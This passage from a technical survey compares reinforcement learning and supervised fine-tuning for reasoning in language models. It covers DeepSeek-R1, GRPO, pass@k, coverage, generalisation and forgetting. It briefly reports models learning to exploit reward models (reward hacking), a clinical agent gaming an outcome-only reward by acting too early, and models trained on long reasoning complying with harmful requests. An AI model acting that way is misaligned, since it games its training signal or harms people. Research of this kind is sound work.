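When a program can check answers, RL doesn't need a model of what people prefer. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, used such checks to train DeepSeek-R1-Zero and DeepSeek-R1, which it released in January 2025. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), published in Nature, describes both models. The company's own report, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), adds experiments with smaller models. Both models write up to thousands of tokens of reasoning before they answer, so training them also tests RL on much longer texts than the Reddit summaries.

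### A reward for the final answer

Both models started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a pretrained model with 671 billion parameters. The "Zero" in R1-Zero means its training skipped SFT. Guo and colleagues skipped it because they suspected that human patterns of reasoning would limit what the model tried. They instructed R1-Zero, in a short template, to write its reasoning and then its answer, each inside its own pair of tags.

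Programs then computed two rewards of equal weight, one for following this format and one for being right. In mathematics, a program compared the final answer with the known one and gave 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. For code, a program ran test cases. Researchers call this RL with verifiable rewards. DeepSeek wrote no reference reasoning and did not score the model's reasoning. It avoided reward models for these tasks because it had seen models learn to exploit them during large-scale RL, and it left out mathematical proofs because their correctness was hard to determine.

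On the 2024 AIME contest, R1-Zero's accuracy with one attempt per problem rose from 15.6% to 77.9% over 10,400 training steps. Taking the most common answer from several attempts raised it to 86.7%. The table compares R1-Zero with DeepSeek-V3, a chat model the company had built from the same pretrained model using more conventional SFT and RL.

| Benchmark | DeepSeek-V3 | R1-Zero |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, school mathematics contest | 39.2% | 77.9% |
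| GPQA Diamond, graduate-level science | 59.1% | 75.8% |
| LiveCodeBench, programming | 36.2% | 50.0% |
| IFEval, following instructions | 86.1% | 46.6% |

R1-Zero improved on tasks like those it trained on but was much worse at following instructions, which its reward didn't measure. During training, its answers grew longer, and it increasingly checked its work and tried alternatives. At one point its use of the word "wait" rose suddenly. The gains probably didn't come from memorising contest problems, since the finished R1 model solved 75% of the 2025 AIME problems, which appeared after its training.

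### One group of sampled answers

Each training step used 32 questions and 16 sampled answers per question. Suppose 2 of the 16 answers to a question are correct and all 16 follow the format. The format reward is then the same for every answer and cancels out. The correctness rewards have a mean of 0.125 and a standard deviation of 0.33, so GRPO gives each correct answer a weight of (1 − 0.125)/0.33 = +2.65 and each wrong one −0.38. The table shows how the weights change with the number of correct answers.

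| Correct answers out of 16 | Weight of each correct answer | Weight of each wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | +3.87 | −0.26 |
| 2 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 8 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 15 | +0.26 | −3.87 |
| 16 | 0 | – |

A rare success therefore gets a large positive weight, and a rare failure gets a large negative one. Every token in an answer gets the same weight, so a pointless detour in a correct solution becomes more probable along with the step that solved the problem. Over many samples, such detours should appear about as often in wrong answers as in correct ones, so their weights should roughly cancel.

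PPO's second network has to predict the reward from a partial answer, which is difficult when the model may later reject what it has written so far. In *DeepSeek-R1*, PPO with its usual settings did considerably worse than GRPO on a mathematics test, but it came close after careful tuning. GRPO's main advantage is therefore that it needs less compute and is easier to run.

### What a written solution cannot express

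A worked solution contains some reasoning z* and a final answer a. SFT raises the probability of this particular text, while RL with a checked answer raises the total probability of every text that ends in the right answer:

SFT: log π(z*, a | x)

RL: p = Σ π(z, a | x), summed over all reasoning z

Suppose a model solves an equation correctly 90% of the time, by factoring, using the quadratic formula or testing values. If the reference solution completes the square, the model's probability for its exact wording might still be one in a trillion trillion. The SFT loss would then be about 55 nats, and training would push the model towards completing the square. The RL objective would be 0.9 whatever the reference solution says, and RL would change only what leads to wrong answers. The Canberra example showed the same problem, but a solution of several thousand tokens has vastly more acceptable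 versions than the name of a city.

The reference solution may also be a poor example to learn from. *DeepSeek-R1* points out that people's written solutions often leave out the reflection and checking that led to them. A model that imitates such a solution gets no practice at noticing mistakes.

A likelihood objective can also allow any reasoning. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* lets the model sample its own reasoning and maximises log p, where p is the probability that the model reaches the correct answer.

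Rewarding only the answer gives full reward to bad reasoning that happens to end correctly. Murphy and Saenz (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Clinical Agents*, trained a small medical model on simulated patients. The model could ask for findings, with a small penalty for each, before choosing a treatment. When only the outcome was rewarded, average reward often rose while the model learned to decide too early. In one simulated emergency, the best procedure was to gather four findings before treatment, but the trained model acted after one. Adding a reward for questions that reduced uncertainty improved results in the diagnosis task. The test set for that task had only two high-risk cases, so the experiment is better evidence that such shortcuts occur than of how often they do.

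### Why R1 began with SFT

If all 16 answers to a question are wrong, every reward equals the mean and every weight is zero, unless only some of the answers followed the format. In that case the model can learn to follow the format, but it still learns nothing about solving the problem. The share of groups with no correct answer is 19% at a success rate of 10%, 85% at 1%, and 98% at 0.1%. SFT can raise the success rate until some sampled answers are correct and RL can reinforce them, as likelihood training did for MIXER.

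R1-Zero could skip SFT because its pretrained model already solved some AIME problems. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, the pretraining text contained a lot of mathematics and code, and some web pages with answers written by OpenAI's models. Weaker starting models gave worse results. In early trials with 7-billion- and 16-billion-parameter models, answers grew longer and more repetitive, and AIME accuracy did not meaningfully improve. Size was not the only factor, because RL later raised Qwen2-Math-7B, a small model specialised in mathematics, to 22.3% on AIME, compared with 7.9% for the version fine-tuned to follow instructions.

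DeepSeek started R1 with SFT for a different reason, which it describes as mainly product-driven. R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese. DeepSeek sampled R1-Zero's reasoning on thousands of problems and kept the answers that were correct and readable. People rewrote some of them in a more natural style, a language model rewrote others to match, and people checked the results. R1's first demonstrations were therefore edited outputs of a model trained with RL. Guo and colleagues report scores after each later stage of training.

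| Model | Latest training stage | AIME 2024 | IFEval | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | RL only | 77.9% | 46.6% | 24.7% |
| R1 Dev1 | SFT on thousands of examples | 59.0% | 71.7% | 50.1% |
| R1 Dev2 | RL on reasoning | 74.0% | 72.0% | 55.8% |
| R1 Dev3 | SFT on about 800,000 examples | 78.1% | 78.1% | 62.1% |
| R1 | RL on reasoning and preferences | 79.8% | 83.3% | 87.6% |

Guo and colleagues describe Dev1's AIME score as a partial loss compared with R1-Zero and attribute the loss to the small number of examples. But Dev1, like R1-Zero, started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, which scored 15.6% at the start of R1-Zero's training. Imitating a few thousand cleaned-up solutions therefore gave Dev1 roughly 70% of the gain that RL gave R1-Zero.

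For the larger SFT stage, DeepSeek sampled solutions from the model produced by the first round of RL and kept about 600,000 correct ones. It added about 200,000 examples of writing, factual questions and other tasks without a simple check. The final RL stage used reward models for helpfulness and safety, but only in the last 400 of its 1,700 steps, because longer training on them could lead to reward hacking. This stage hardly changed AIME accuracy but raised the AlpacaEval win rate by 25 points.

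SFT can also leave gaps that RL doesn't fill. When Murphy and Saenz left a rare high-risk behaviour out of their demonstrations, RL did not reliably restore it, even though the model could still sample the missing action. Rare cases contribute little to the average reward, and a policy that seldom tries the right action gets few chances to learn from it.

### Passing the skill on by imitation

DeepSeek also fine-tuned several smaller open models on the 800,000 examples, without RL. Training a student model on a teacher's outputs is a form of distillation. For comparison, the company trained one of the pretrained models, Qwen2.5-32B, with RL instead, for more than 10,000 steps. The table gives the results from *DeepSeek-R1*.

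| Training of the 32B model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Its own RL | 47.0% | 91.6% | 55.0% | 40.2% |
| SFT on R1's examples | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% | 57.2% |

SFT scored higher on every test, by more than 25 points on AIME. Training with the token-by-token loss can clearly teach long reasoning when the demonstrations contain it, so a model can learn by imitation a skill that another model developed through RL. This is the best evidence so far that much of RL's value is in producing good training text.

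Gudibande and colleagues had found that models trained to imitate ChatGPT copied its style but gained little ability. DeepSeek's dataset differed in several ways that probably mattered. It contained the full reasoning, not just polished answers, and most of it covered the kinds of problems in the tests. Programs had also removed many of the wrong solutions. The dataset was also far larger, at about 4.3 billion tokens compared with at most 150 million.

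The comparison does not show that SFT can replace RL, because the demonstrations came from a much larger model that DeepSeek had trained with RL. Some of the student's gain may also come from what the teacher learned in pretraining. A developer whose model is already the best available has no stronger teacher to copy. DeepSeek also expected RL after distillation to improve the small models substantially, but did not test this.

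### Whether RL adds ability or concentrates it

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, asked whether RL lets a model solve problems that it couldn't solve before. They used pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. If each answer is right with probability p,

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Researchers compared pretrained or fine-tuned models with RL-trained versions on mathematics, programming and questions about images. The RL models did better with one attempt per problem, but the starting models overtook them as the number of attempts grew. On Minerva, a mathematics benchmark, a pretrained 32-billion-parameter model solved about 9% more problems than its RL version when each had 128 attempts per problem. In another run, RL raised the share of training problems solved in one attempt (pass@1) from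 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share solved at least once in 256 attempts (pass@256) fell steadily.

Two questions are enough to reproduce this pattern.

| Question | Success rate before RL | Success rate after RL | pass@64 before | pass@64 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5% | 50% | 96% | nearly 100% |
| B | 2% | 0% | 73% | 0% |
| Average | 3.5% | 25% | 84% | 50% |

The average success rate rises sevenfold, but pass@64 falls by 34 points. The tenfold improvement on question A raises its pass@64 by less than four points, while losing the 2% chance on question B lowers its pass@64 by 73. A user who gets one answer would much prefer the model after RL, but someone with a reliable checker who is able to run 64 attempts would prefer the model before it.

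Yue and colleagues conclude that current RL makes a model more likely to use solutions it could already write, and that its reasoning ability remains bounded by the starting model. On AIME, the pretrained model solved nearly all the problems that the RL model solved. The RL model's solutions also had low perplexity under the pretrained model, which means the pretrained model was likely to write similar text, although this test covered only two problems. *Reasoning with Sampling* provides further evidence, since it got accuracy similar to RL's from a pretrained model by changing only how answers were sampled.

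Lucky guesses could inflate these results. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program that guessed at random would get 64% of the problems right at least once in 1,024 attempts. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind correct answers to some of the hardest problems. On GSM8K, a set of school word problems, the pretrained model had at least one valid solution for 24 of the 25 hard questions it got right. They found the same pattern in programming, where a guess is very unlikely to pass every test, so guessing does not seem to explain the results.

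Lower variety explains part of the gap in pass@k. When the researchers raised the RL model's temperature until its entropy matched the pretrained model's, its pass@k improved slightly but remained below the pretrained model's. A KL penalty left pass@1 about the same and made pass@128 much worse.

A 7-billion-parameter model distilled from R1 (fine-tuned on R1's solutions) beat its pretrained version at every k. SFT on a stronger model's text can therefore widen the range of problems a model solves, while RL on the model's own text often narrowed it.

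The experiments cover RL as open projects practised it in early 2025. Yue and colleagues leave open whether much more training would change the result. Liu, Diao and colleagues replied in *ProRL* (2025) that prolonged RL does expand what a model can solve. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) makes a similar claim for training on a planned sequence of problems.

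In *Select and Improve*, Krishnamurthy and colleagues studied the question with problems whose possible solutions they controlled. The problems used arithmetic on 11 numbers with scrambled names. In some, the task was to find the result of a series of steps, and in others it was to find the starting number from the result. A solver could work forwards, which suits the first kind, or backwards, which suits the second. They fine-tuned a 1.5-billion-parameter model on problems of 2 to 5 steps, using forward solutions, backward solutions or a random mixture. They then ran GRPO and tested the models on problems of 6 to 9 steps.

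| Solutions in the SFT data | After SFT | After RL on 2–5 steps | After RL on 6–9 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backward only | 24.5% | 18.4% | 50.8% |
| Forward only | 57.0% | 48.0% | 58.3% |
| Mixed | 47.0% | 60.0% | 95.7% |

The mixed model improved most because RL taught it to match the method to the problem, which the researchers call strategy selection. This took only about 40 training steps. RL did not teach the other two models the method missing from their demonstrations. The backward-only model's score rose from 38.9% to 96.0% on problems that suited its method but stayed at about 12% on the rest.

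That rise to 96.0% came partly from the model getting better at carrying out a method on longer problems, not just from choosing between existing methods. The researchers call this strategy improvement, and it happened only when the RL problems were harder than those in the SFT data. RL also taught a model to link three to five small problems if SFT had shown it how to link two, but not if SFT had shown only single problems. Krishnamurthy and colleagues note that this conflicts with another study, in which RL taught models to combine skills they had learned separately. They also accept that new abilities appear to emerge from continued RL on difficult problems, as *ProRL* argues.

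Whether such gains count as new ability depends partly on whether we look at single steps or whole problems. Suppose a problem needs ten steps and a model gets each one right half the time. It solves the whole problem once in 1,024 attempts on average, and its pass@64 is about 6%. If RL raises each step to 95%, the model solves the problem about 60% of the time and pass@64 is nearly 100%. The model can now usually solve a problem it almost never solved before, though RL has only made it more reliable at steps it could already do. Yue and colleagues' results are good evidence that short RL runs can narrow a model's range, but they do not establish a permanent limit on what RL can build from smaller skills.

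### Cross-entropy and coverage

If RL has to start from answers the model can already sample, a developer needs to know which model offers the best starting point. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, show that the likelihood loss can be a poor guide. Let D be the distribution that produced the training answers and π the model. Their measure, the coverage profile, is

Cov_N = the probability that D(y | x) / π(y | x) ≥ N, with y drawn from D

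This measure is the share of good answers that are at least N times less likely under the model, π, than under the distribution of good answers, D, so a lower value is better. The average over D of the logarithm of the ratio D/π is KL(D ‖ π), the amount by which the model's loss exceeds the lowest possible loss. This average can be small even when the model gives almost no probability to a few good answers.

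Suppose D always answers correctly and two models both have an excess loss of 2 nats. One gives correct answers a total probability of 13.5% on every question. The other is perfect on nine questions out of ten, but on the tenth it gives correct answers a probability of about one in 485 million.

| Model | Excess loss | pass@1 | pass@64 | Cov_64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fairly weak on every question | 2 nats | 13.5% | 99.99% | 0 |
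| Perfect on 90%, hopeless on 10% | 2 nats | 90% | 90% | 10% |

The model that is fairly weak on every question scores much worse with one attempt, but it is the better candidate for RL. On every question, about 90% of its groups of 16 attempts contain a correct answer. The other model would need around 30 million groups to find one correct answer to a question it can't do, so RL would leave its accuracy near 90% unless training on other questions helped it with those it can't do.

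Chen and colleagues prove that good coverage is necessary and sufficient for best-of-N sampling. They say its role in RL is less well understood, although researchers think RL needs some form of it. In their experiments on finding paths through graphs, coverage could get worse during training even as the excess loss kept falling. Coverage was also the better predictor of pass@N when N was large. This may be one reason the InstructGPT team got better results by choosing its SFT models with a reward model instead of the validation loss.

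Their theory also supports likelihood training. The excess loss on a whole answer tends to grow with the answer's length, since small errors at each token add up, but coverage need not get worse. Coverage can also improve with less data. Suppose one answer in a thousand is of a rare type that never appears in the training examples, and the model gives that type zero probability. The excess loss is then infinite, but Cov_N is only 0.1% for any N. Next-token training can therefore prepare a model well for RL even when the model's loss is high. Chen and colleagues recommend choosing between checkpoints by comparing them in a tournament designed to favour coverage.

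In RL, the objective determines how much weight training gives to questions the model rarely gets right. If p is the model's success rate on a question, maximising the average of p across questions gives each question's gradient, ∇p, a weight of 1. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the question's rewards, which is √(p(1 − p)) for right-or-wrong answers, so with large groups the weight is 1/√(p(1 − p)). *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* uses a weight of 1/p.

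| Success rate p | Plain RL | GRPO | Maximum likelihood RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 | 10.1 | 100 |
| 10% | 1 | 3.3 | 10 |
| 50% | 1 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 90% | 1 | 3.3 | 1.1 |

GRPO gives the same weight to questions the model answers correctly 90% and 10% of the time, while the log objective gives more weight to harder questions. The log objective should therefore make training less likely to abandon a question like B in the pass@64 example, where a small chance of success is worth preserving. But training can't use a correct answer that the model didn't sample, whatever the weighting. With groups of 16, the model samples no correct answer 85% of the time for a question with a 1% success rate, so the question's average weight under the log objective is about 15 instead of 100.

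## Card games and forgetting tests that compare the two methods

A model can do well on problems like those it trained on and still fail when the rules change slightly. *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) used a card game and a navigation task to compare how SFT-trained and RL-trained models handle such changes.

### New rules and new images

In the card game, the model gets four playing cards and has to write a formula that uses each number once and equals 24. The jack, queen and king all count as 10 during training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. The prompt states the rule each time. With a 4, a 5, a 7 and a king, the formula (7 − 5) × 10 + 4 is correct in training. Under the new rule, it becomes (7 − 5) × 13 + 4, which equals 30, so the model has to find (13 − 5) × (7 − 4) instead.

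In the navigation task, the model follows written directions through a city. During training it gives its turns as compass directions, but in the test it has to use words such as "left" and "slightly right". Both tasks have a text version and an image version. The image versions can also change what the model sees. In the card game, it trains on black suits and is tested on red ones. In the navigation task, it trains on routes in New York and is tested on routes in nine cities around the world.

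Chu and colleagues first trained Llama-3.2-Vision-11B, an open model that reads text and images, with SFT. They then continued from that checkpoint with either PPO or more SFT, using equal compute for each.

| Changed test | Shared start | More SFT | RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card game in text, new card values | 11.5% | 3.4% | 15.0% |
| Card game in images, new card values | 11.2% | 5.6% | 14.2% |
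| Navigation in text, new direction words | 80.8% | 1.3% | 91.8% |
| Navigation in images, new direction words | 35.7% | 2.5% | 45.0% |
| Card game in images, red suits | 23.6% | 13.7% | 41.2% |
| Navigation in images, other cities | 16.7% | 11.1% | 77.8% |

RL raised every score and SFT lowered every one. The last row comes from 18 routes, so SFT's loss there is one route and RL's gain is eleven. The two rows with new direction words give scores for single steps rather than whole routes. In the image version, neither method completed more than 1% of whole routes.

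When tested under the rules used in training, SFT generally did well, so it had learned the tasks. The exception was the card game with images, where no SFT setting got above 30% and RL did better. Chu and colleagues suspect that SFT fitted the many reasoning tokens well but not the few that name the cards. Misreading a card makes the answer wrong, but the SFT loss gives the card tokens no extra weight.

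During RL, a checking program also flagged wrong answers and let the model try again. RL gained 5.99 points on the new card values with ten checks per problem but only 0.48 with one, so much of the benefit depended on using feedback. To see whether SFT lacked only this practice, the researchers added failed attempts and the checker's messages to its training data, but SFT still got worse on the new rule.

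RL did not work without the first round of SFT. The original model wrote long, rambling responses from which the program could not extract an answer, and no RL run improved it. RL also failed when it started from a navigation checkpoint that SFT had badly overfitted. This checkpoint got under 1% of steps right with the new direction words, and the model kept following the training rule.

### A model that ignores the rule

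Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025), in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, reproduced SFT's failure and looked for its cause. They used the card game and Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. For some tests they built "fake" versions, where the prompt stated a new rule but the program still scored answers by the old one. In most cases, SFT models did nearly as well on these as under the training conditions. They could still solve the puzzles but were ignoring the new rule in the prompt.

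The likelihood loss does not train a model to use a sentence that never changes, so Lin and colleagues varied it. In Sokoban they replaced the words for the four moves with random words, different in each example, and in the card game they used several sets of card values. Models trained with ordinary SFT then did well on rules they had not seen, and their scores in the fake versions collapsed, which is the desired result.

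Varied prompts did not prepare the model for harder puzzles, such as larger grids or five cards. Adding written reasoning to the demonstrations did, and with both changes SFT matched or beat RL on these tasks. But Lin and colleagues took that reasoning from the correct answers of a model they had first trained with RL on each task. The SFT model was therefore imitating a skill that RL had helped to produce, as were the small models distilled from R1.

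Fixed prompts also don't explain why RL did better in the original experiment. Chu and colleagues trained their RL models on a single rule too, yet those models' answers still depended on the rule in the prompt.

### Longer training and better demonstrations

Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, tested whether earlier studies had used too little training, poor data or weak models. They fine-tuned Qwen3-14B-Base, a pretrained model, on 20,480 mathematics problems with long, checked solutions from a larger model. After one epoch, the model had improved a lot at mathematics, but some other abilities had hardly changed or got worse, as earlier studies had found. After eight epochs, most of the scores that had fallen had risen above their starting level.

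Answer length rose sharply while scores were falling, then declined as they recovered. Early in training, the model copied the look of long reasoning and kept exploring unproductive paths. Later it checked its work more and reached correct answers sooner. Repeating examples also helped. With 640 training steps of the same size, eight passes through 2,500 examples gave 61.7% on AIME 2024, compared with 48.0% for one pass through 20,000 examples. Clear overfitting appeared mainly when the researchers combined a high, constant learning rate with 16 epochs.

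The choice of demonstrations made a large difference even with the same training schedule.

| SFT data | AIME 2024 | LiveCodeBench | GPQA Diamond | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.7% | 37.5% | 44.1% | 64.2% |
| Mathematics, long reasoning | 66.0% | 55.1% | 63.3% | 68.9% |
| Same solutions, reasoning removed | 17.0% | 40.3% | 48.3% | 71.7% |
| NuminaMath, a public collection | 14.0% | 20.4% | 38.4% | 52.8% |
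| Countdown, long reasoning | 41.7% | 43.8% | 53.0% | 61.3% |

Countdown is an arithmetic game much like the one Chu and colleagues used. When the demonstrations included long reasoning, SFT on this game improved the model's performance in programming and science. The model had probably learned habits that also help with other problems, such as checking a result and going back after a mistake. Weaker models given the same mathematics data gained little or got worse, and their answers grew longer.

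These results refute the general claim that SFT only memorises. They don't show that SFT generalises as well as RL, because Ren and colleagues compare the SFT models with the pretrained model. Models trained on long reasoning also complied with harmful requests more often, sometimes after reasoning that the answer was "for educational purposes". Removing the reasoning from the demonstrations made this increase much smaller.

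### RL as a repair of earlier SFT

Chu and colleagues compared RL with SFT from a single checkpoint. Two later papers, both with Jin as first author, tracked accuracy on the changed card game throughout SFT. It peaked early, then fell while accuracy under the training rule kept rising. The card-game results below come from *RL Is Neither a Panacea Nor a Mirage* (Jin, Lv and colleagues, 2025). The other rows come from *RL Fine-Tuning Heals OOD Forgetting in SFT*, in which Jin, Luan and colleagues (2025) trained models on mathematics and tested them on six benchmarks of other abilities. The RL stage in those experiments used DAPO, a later variant of GRPO.

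| Model and test | Best SFT checkpoint | End of SFT | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 11B, changed card game | 17.5% | 9.0% | 15.4% |
| Qwen 7B, changed card game | 19.7% | 17.1% | 19.7% |
| Qwen 7B, six benchmarks | 55.3% | 51.1% | 54.6% |
| Qwen 3B, six benchmarks | 46.4% | 42.0% | 43.6% |

RL recovered from about a third to nearly all of what SFT had lost, but did not beat the best SFT checkpoint. Both papers conclude that RL mainly restores lost ability. The comparison somewhat favors SFT, because the researchers chose its best checkpoint using the changed tests. A developer who watched only the ordinary validation loss, which was still falling, would have kept training past that point.

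RL could repair the Llama model only from checkpoints between steps 420 and 1,200, when the model solved roughly 40% to 80% of problems under the training rule. Jin, Luan and colleagues attribute these limits to the balance of rewards. If nearly all answers are right or nearly all are wrong, they get almost the same reward, and RL has little to learn from.

The papers also examined the weight matrices. A matrix stretches its input along certain directions. Fine-tuning rotated these directions but hardly changed the amount of stretching, and rotating some of them back restored much of the lost accuracy. This helps locate the damage but doesn't explain why the two methods differ, because *RL Is Neither a Panacea Nor a Mirage* found nearly the same pattern of rotation under SFT and RL.

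Jin found that performance peaked early and then declined, which conflicts with Ren's finding that it dipped early and then recovered. The type of data cannot fully explain the conflict, because the mathematics runs in both studies drew on the same open project. Ren's models were mostly newer and larger, and eight epochs may have taken their training further. If so, some of Jin's final SFT checkpoints could come from a dip that more SFT would have reversed without RL.

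### Forgetting old skills

Fine-tuning on a new task can also damage unrelated skills, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) compared how much forgetting SFT and RL cause at the same accuracy on the new task. The researchers trained Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions or using software tools. The RL runs used GRPO with a right-or-wrong reward and no KL penalty. Because a lower learning rate can reduce forgetting under either method, the researchers trained dozens of models with different settings and compared each method's best trade-offs between new-task accuracy and forgetting.

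With RL, accuracy on the new task rose while scores on six older benchmarks stayed nearly the same. SFT also improved performance on the new task, but the older scores fell, most sharply in mathematics. A robot-control model showed the same difference.

A smaller experiment, in which models could be trained to completion many times, tested what determined the amount of forgetting. A network that had already learned to recognise clothing was trained to look at a handwritten digit and name any digit of the same parity, so "0", "2" and "8" were all correct for a picture of a 4. How much of its clothing recognition it lost depended on the KL divergence between the original and trained models, measured on the digit task. A single simple curve relating forgetting to this divergence explained 96% of the variation in forgetting across both SFT and RL. The size of the change in the weights explained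 34% to 58%. In the language-model experiments, KL divergence explained 71%.

Suppose the network starts with the probabilities below for a picture of a 4, and the SFT labels use "0" for every even digit.

| Answer | Start | Ideal RL | SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| "4" | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0 |
| "8" | 0.19 | 0.24 | 0 |
| "0" | 0.01 | 0.01 | 1 |
| Odd digits | 0.20 | 0 | 0 |
| KL(trained ‖ start) | – | 0.22 nats | 4.61 nats |

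Both trained models always answer correctly, but the SFT model has moved much further from the original model. RL samples answers the model already gives and shifts probability from the wrong ones to the right ones. SFT raises the probability of whatever answer the labels contain, however unlikely that answer was before training.

The RL column is the closest possible solution. Let p be the starting model's probability of being right, and let C be its distribution over correct answers only. For any policy q that is always right,

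KL(q ‖ start) = KL(q ‖ C) − log p

The first term is zero when q equals C, so the smallest possible distance is −log p, or 0.22 nats for p = 0.8. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, under idealised conditions, policy-gradient training reaches the closest correct policy. Real RL only approximates this. Exact convergence would preserve the relative frequencies of correct answers, but Yue and colleagues found that RL reduced variety.

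If forgetting depends on distance, SFT should cause little of it when the labels are close to the model's own answers. In the digit task, the researchers calculated the closest correct labels, and SFT on them caused less forgetting than RL. SFT on answers from an RL-trained model matched RL's trade-off between learning the new task and forgetting old ones. The damage therefore depends on how far the labels are from the model's own answers, not on the likelihood loss itself.

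RL could also have an advantage because it penalizes wrong answers. To separate this effect from that of sampling, Shenfeld and colleagues compared four objectives on the chemistry task. REINFORCE with rewards of 1 and 0 and no baseline, which is SFT on the model's own correct answers, behaved like GRPO. SimPO, a relative of DPO that lowers the probability of wrong answers from another model, behaved like SFT. Sampling from the current model prevented forgetting, whether or not the objective penalized wrong answers.

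*Retaining by Doing* (2025) also attributes most of RL's advantage to on-policy data, but one of its results does not fit this explanation well. SFT on answers generated entirely by the starting model still caused severe forgetting, although such answers should be close to ideal labels. One possible reason is that the model fits too narrowly to a fixed set of texts when they are repeated over many steps. Generating new answers at the start of each epoch could be enough to reduce the forgetting. The next section covers methods that keep the sampling but need no reward.

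KL divergence has been a less reliable predictor elsewhere. *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) tested it on models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. Greater divergence correlated with more forgetting on one dataset but often with less on another, though each correlation used only six models. *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (2026) proves that a small divergence on the old task's prompts limits forgetting, but that a small divergence on the new task's prompts does so only if the two sets of prompts are similar enough. This gives a reason to expect exceptions. Shenfeld and colleagues measured divergence on the new task's prompts, and say they don't know why it should affect unrelated skills.

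### SFT as a policy gradient

The pull towards a distant target also appears when SFT is written as RL, as Wu and colleagues do. If y* is the reference answer, and 1(y = y*) is 1 for the reference and 0 for every other answer, then

∇log π(y* | x) = Σ π(y | x) · [1(y = y*) / π(y | x)] · ∇log π(y | x)

The term in brackets is the reward, so a reference with a probability of 0.001 gets a reward of 1,000. The model would sample it once in 1,000 attempts, so its average weight is 1. A reference with a probability of 0.5 gets a reward of 2, and its average weight is also 1. With an ordinary reward of 1, the average weights would be 0.001 and 0.5.

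Dynamic fine-tuning (DFT), introduced by Wu and colleagues, removes the factor 1/π by multiplying the loss by the model's probability. Using the probability of the whole answer would nearly stop training, because a 500-token solution in which every token has a probability of 0.9 has a total probability of about 10⁻²³. DFT therefore weights each token separately. This makes it less like RL than the derivation suggests, since the prefixes still come from the reference answer and other correct answers still get no credit.

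Li, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Log Likelihood*, treat DFT as one of a family of losses, (1 − p^α)/α, where p is the probability of the reference token. As α approaches 0, the loss becomes that of ordinary SFT. Setting α = 1 gives DFT, which has the same gradient as the loss −p because p∇log p equals ∇p. For any α, the gradient with respect to the reference token's logit has magnitude p^α(1 − p). The researchers also tried ordinary SFT on only tokens with a probability of at least 0.2.

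| Token probability | SFT | DFT | SFT with a cutoff at 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.999 | 0.001 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.10 |

On five mathematics benchmarks, Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 20.2% before training, 22.7% after SFT, 36.5% with the loss −p and 38.2% with the cutoff. The cutoff did as well as the smooth weighting from −p, so most of the benefit here seems to come from ignoring improbable tokens.

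DFT helps only when the model's predictions are good before training. In mathematics, where it helped, the Qwen model initially gave the solutions an average token probability of 0.81. In medical reasoning, where the average was about 0.50, DFT and ordinary SFT did equally well. On puzzles about letters drawn with text characters, the average was about 0.01 and ordinary SFT did better, as one would expect if DFT slows the learning of unfamiliar material.

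The training data may have made DFT look better too. Both Wu's and Li's mathematics experiments used NuminaMath, the dataset that lowered most of Qwen3-14B's scores in Ren's experiments. DFT may have filtered out mistakes in these solutions by ignoring surprising tokens, so a model trained on better solutions might gain less from it.

### Choosing the weights differently

Zhu, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning*, found that DFT could make a model worse. They trained LLaMA-2-7B on 10,000 medical questions and tested it on three medical benchmarks. Average accuracy was 31.4% before training, 33.4% after SFT and 29.2% after DFT. DFT also moved the model far from the original. Adding a KL penalty to keep the model closer to the original raised DFT's average to 42.0%, but the same kind of penalty lowered plain SFT's to 31.0%, so staying close was not enough on its own.

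*PriFT* (Wang, Salzmann and colleagues, 2026) traces the drift to a feedback loop. Tokens that start with a high probability get large weights, which make them more probable and increase their weights further, while tokens that start with a low probability fall towards zero. PriFT breaks the loop by taking the token weights from a frozen copy of the original model. With 10,000 medical questions, this method scored 35.8%, compared with 33.4% for SFT.

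In another test, they used the frozen model to select half the tokens. Training on the less probable half gave 35.7% on medical questions, and training on the more probable half gave 30.6%. The less probable tokens were apparently more useful here, which counts against the idea that probable tokens are the best to train on.

Gu, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *What Should SFT Learn?*, argue that a low probability cannot distinguish a poor token from the very step that a demonstration should teach. Their method, CIG-SFT, asks how much the problem itself helps to predict the token. A frozen copy of the model computes the token's probability twice, with the same preceding solution text but with and without the problem. If these probabilities are p₁ and p₀, the score is

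c = log(p₁/p₀) / (−log p₀), limited to values between 0 and 1

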